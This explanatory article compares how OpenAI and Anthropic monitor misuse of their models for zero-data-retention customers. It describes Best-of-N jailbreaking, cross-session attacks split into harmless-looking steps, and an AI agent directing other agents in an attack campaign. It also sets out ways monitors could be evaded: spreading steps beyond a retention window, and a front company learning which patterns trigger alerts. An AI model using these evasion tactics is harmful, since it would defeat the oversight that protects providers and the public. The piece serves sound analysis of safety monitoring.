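Both companies argue that some misuse can be seen only by looking across many requests, while the safety checks under ZDR examined each request separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or which attacks security tools can detect in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might suggest a cyberattack.

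Checks on individual requests miss links between conversations more than links within them. A program that calls a model through an API usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a check on the latest request can also read the earlier messages. But the check can't connect that conversation with one from last week or from another account.

One of Anthropic's reasons is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also cites data extortion, the 2025 espionage campaign and stolen customer credentials. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

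These examples show that an overseer needs some memory of past requests. They don't show that the memory has to consist of the conversations themselves. A provider can also remember metadata, and Anthropic already kept classifier results under ZDR. The three kinds of memory help with different problems:

| Misuse | Stored metadata | Stored classifier results | Stored conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
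| Stolen key | New address, new software or a jump in volume | A sudden rise in flagged requests | What the thief is using the model for |
| Hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt | A burst of requests of similar length | An unusually high number of flags | That the prompts are variations of one another |
| An attack split into harmless-looking steps | Speed and volume, if the attacker hurries | Little, if no single step triggers a flag | That the steps have the same target |

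Detecting stolen keys is the weakest reason for storing conversations. Anthropic says stolen keys are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, but metadata alone can often reveal such behaviour.

Classifier results could be very useful against Best-of-N jailbreaking. If each variation of a prompt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Even if the classifier flags only a fifth of those attempts, the account collects about 60 flags. An ordinary customer who triggers one flag per 1,000 requests would average 0.3 flags over 300 requests. A provider that stored only the number of flags would easily notice the difference. It would also notice honest security companies, whose work triggers the classifier every day, and would have to ask them what they were doing.

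Houze's example makes a better case for storing conversations. In metadata, the two conversations appear only as two requests of ordinary length. A classifier could label one "software weakness" and the other "remote access", but many IT workers ask about both in the same week. The conversations are suspicious because both concern the same company and the user doesn't work there. Labels would record this only if their designers had thought to include the target's name, and then they would reveal nearly as much as the conversations themselves.

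With stored conversations, a provider can also investigate questions that nobody had thought to ask when the requests arrived. If it learns of a new attack technique on the 20th of the month, it can search the previous weeks for earlier uses and label them, which it could not do if the conversations had been deleted.

It is less clear how long the memory has to last. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic calls for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue for 30 days in particular. A patient attacker could exploit any fixed limit by spreading out an attack. If an attack has five steps, 12 days apart, no 30-day period contains more than three. The metadata and classifier results could remain useful for longer, because a provider can keep them after it deletes the conversations.

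### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's ZDR customers keep the stored conversations themselves. Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, together with OpenAI's own description, gives these steps:

1. The model answers a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check it.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
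3. It writes this record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. An automated system reads related records together and looks for patterns. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the records.
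5. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer investigates, and can choose to show OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal.

The second step limits what the system can find. In Houze's example, neither conversation looks harmful, so the classifiers might refer neither. If the sampling rule saves 10% of such requests at random, the system would have both conversations only 1% of the time. Sampling works much better against a long campaign. If an attacker sends 100 harmless-looking requests in a month, the system will save about ten of them and is almost certain to have at least two to compare. Convective doesn't give the real sampling rate, and the classifiers may refer many more exchanges than assumed here.

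OpenAI has two other arrangements for customers whose ZDR it withdraws for a particular model. "Private Retention" stores encrypted content on OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff can review it only if the law requires them to. "Safety Retention" lets staff read content that classifiers have flagged, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. So although OpenAI has promised to keep offering ZDR, some approved customers may be unable to use it with some models.

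### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system also puts the record in the customer's hands:

1. The prompts and responses go to the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's access rules. The customer can also encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems read a "rolling window" of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also look for stolen credentials and for agents that exceed their users' intentions.
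3. If they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect it from its storage or feed it into the software its security team uses to track other alerts.
4. The customer's staff open the original conversations and decide what happened.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. A campaign that used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service would therefore be split between two monitoring systems.

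Anthropic lists features that don't work with the arrangement, including large batches of requests and the service that hosts AI agents on Anthropic's servers. Customers also pay their cloud company to store the data and for each time a system reads it, although Anthropic charges nothing.

The table compares the two systems with the June rule:

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
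|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations? | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Which conversations? | All, for 30 days | Referred or sampled ones, for 30 days | Those in a window of undisclosed length |
| Can a machine read them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the provider's staff read them? | Yes, if flagged | Only if the customer shares them | Not as part of the review |
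| Who investigates? | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |

Both new systems, like Clio, let a machine read the content of conversations and limit what people learn from it, except that the customer's own staff can see everything. "Zero data retention" now means that the provider doesn't keep the conversations, even though its system requires the customer to keep some of them.

### How well do they work?

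Nobody outside the companies can tell from the published descriptions whether storing conversations is necessary. The announcements and data-retention documentation give no detection rate or false positive rate for either system. They also don't compare either system with one that keeps only metadata or classifier results, which would be the most useful test.

In the roughly comparable study of AI agents' tool calls, the detector did much better on new tasks with content than with metadata. This supports the companies' view that content contains evidence metadata lacks. But the detector assessed each session separately, much as the old ZDR checks covered one request at a time, so the study doesn't show how much a longer memory adds.

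A customer could measure part of this itself. With the provider's permission, its security team could spread a simulated attack over several accounts and days and see whether an alert arrived. Fifty of these exercises would give a rough detection rate for attacks the team could think of. Alerts about honest employees would give a rough false positive rate. Large banks already pay specialists to run simulated attacks on the banks' networks, but a small business probably couldn't afford it.

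### What customers can verify

Customers can confirm some of the providers' promises. They can see that the records are in their own storage, check the logs to see when a system read them, and confirm that alerts arrive. It is much harder to check what happens to a conversation while the provider's system is reading it.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the advisory firm Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is entirely workable, since security teams have relied on derived signals for a generation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says verification is the difficult part. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something, so customers should ask what it stores.

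OpenAI's answer is partly technical. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. With these methods, which Google's sealed computers also use, a customer could withhold its key from any program whose signed fingerprint it didn't recognise.

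Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Safety teams have to update detectors often because attackers change their methods, and every update changes the fingerprint. If customers had to approve each version, an urgent fix could take weeks to reach all of them. If they approved updates automatically, the fingerprint would give them little control. Tetali also mentions appeals, which are difficult when the person deciding can't see the evidence.

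Customers have praised the companies' designs. Wells Fargo's head of information security said that EFS gave the bank exactly what it asked for. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. But Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, and their praise appears in Anthropic's own announcement. They are good judges of whether the system meets a bank's data rules, but they had little basis for judging how much misuse it would catch, since it had not yet been released.

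Both providers also have a commercial interest, since each wants regulated businesses as customers and would benefit if those businesses believed its system was private and safe. Anthropic's warning in August that its rule could hurt its business is more convincing than most such statements, because the company was arguing against its own short-term interest. Its September announcement is easier to explain by commercial interest.

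### When the customer is the suspect

Both systems leave most of the investigation to the customer. Help Net Security tells security teams that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Gogia says ZDR moves the burden of gathering evidence without removing it. Anthropic replies that regulated customers asked for this, because their own staff already have the training and permission to read sensitive material.

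This makes sense for much of the misuse likely to occur under ZDR. Providers approve ZDR customers individually, so a criminal can't just sign up with a prepaid card. Misuse is more likely to come from a thief with a stolen key, a dishonest employee, a user of the customer's product or a misbehaving agent. In each case the customer is a victim, or at least has a reason to stop the misuse, and it knows more about its own staff and users than the provider does.

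Alerting the customer makes much less sense if the customer is the abuser. A front company that passed the approval process would receive an alert about its own attack. It could ignore the alert, and it would learn which pattern the system had recognised and could avoid that pattern next time.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can close the account without reading any conversations, but its staff couldn't check whether the automated judgement was right. The customer could share its conversations to clear itself, and the encrypted records would probably be harder to forge than an ordinary log. If the customer deleted them instead, OpenAI's index would presumably show that they were missing, which would itself be a reason for suspicion.

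OpenAI can also move a suspected customer to Safety Retention and have its staff read flagged content. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which would give an abuser time to stop or switch providers.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer but doesn't explain what Anthropic receives. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review the conversations. Yet Anthropic's general terms for ZDR allow it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years and don't specify whether this exception applies to EFS. If it does, customers have less privacy than the announcement suggests; otherwise, Anthropic may have to rely on a malicious customer to report itself.

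Campaigns that cross several customers raise a similar problem. If a thief uses keys stolen from ten companies, the conversations are in ten separate stores, and each company can investigate only its own. The announcements mention coordination across accounts but don't explain whether the systems can compare different customers' content. A provider that receives ten alerts of the same category could still look for a shared network address or matching times, but it would need metadata to do so.
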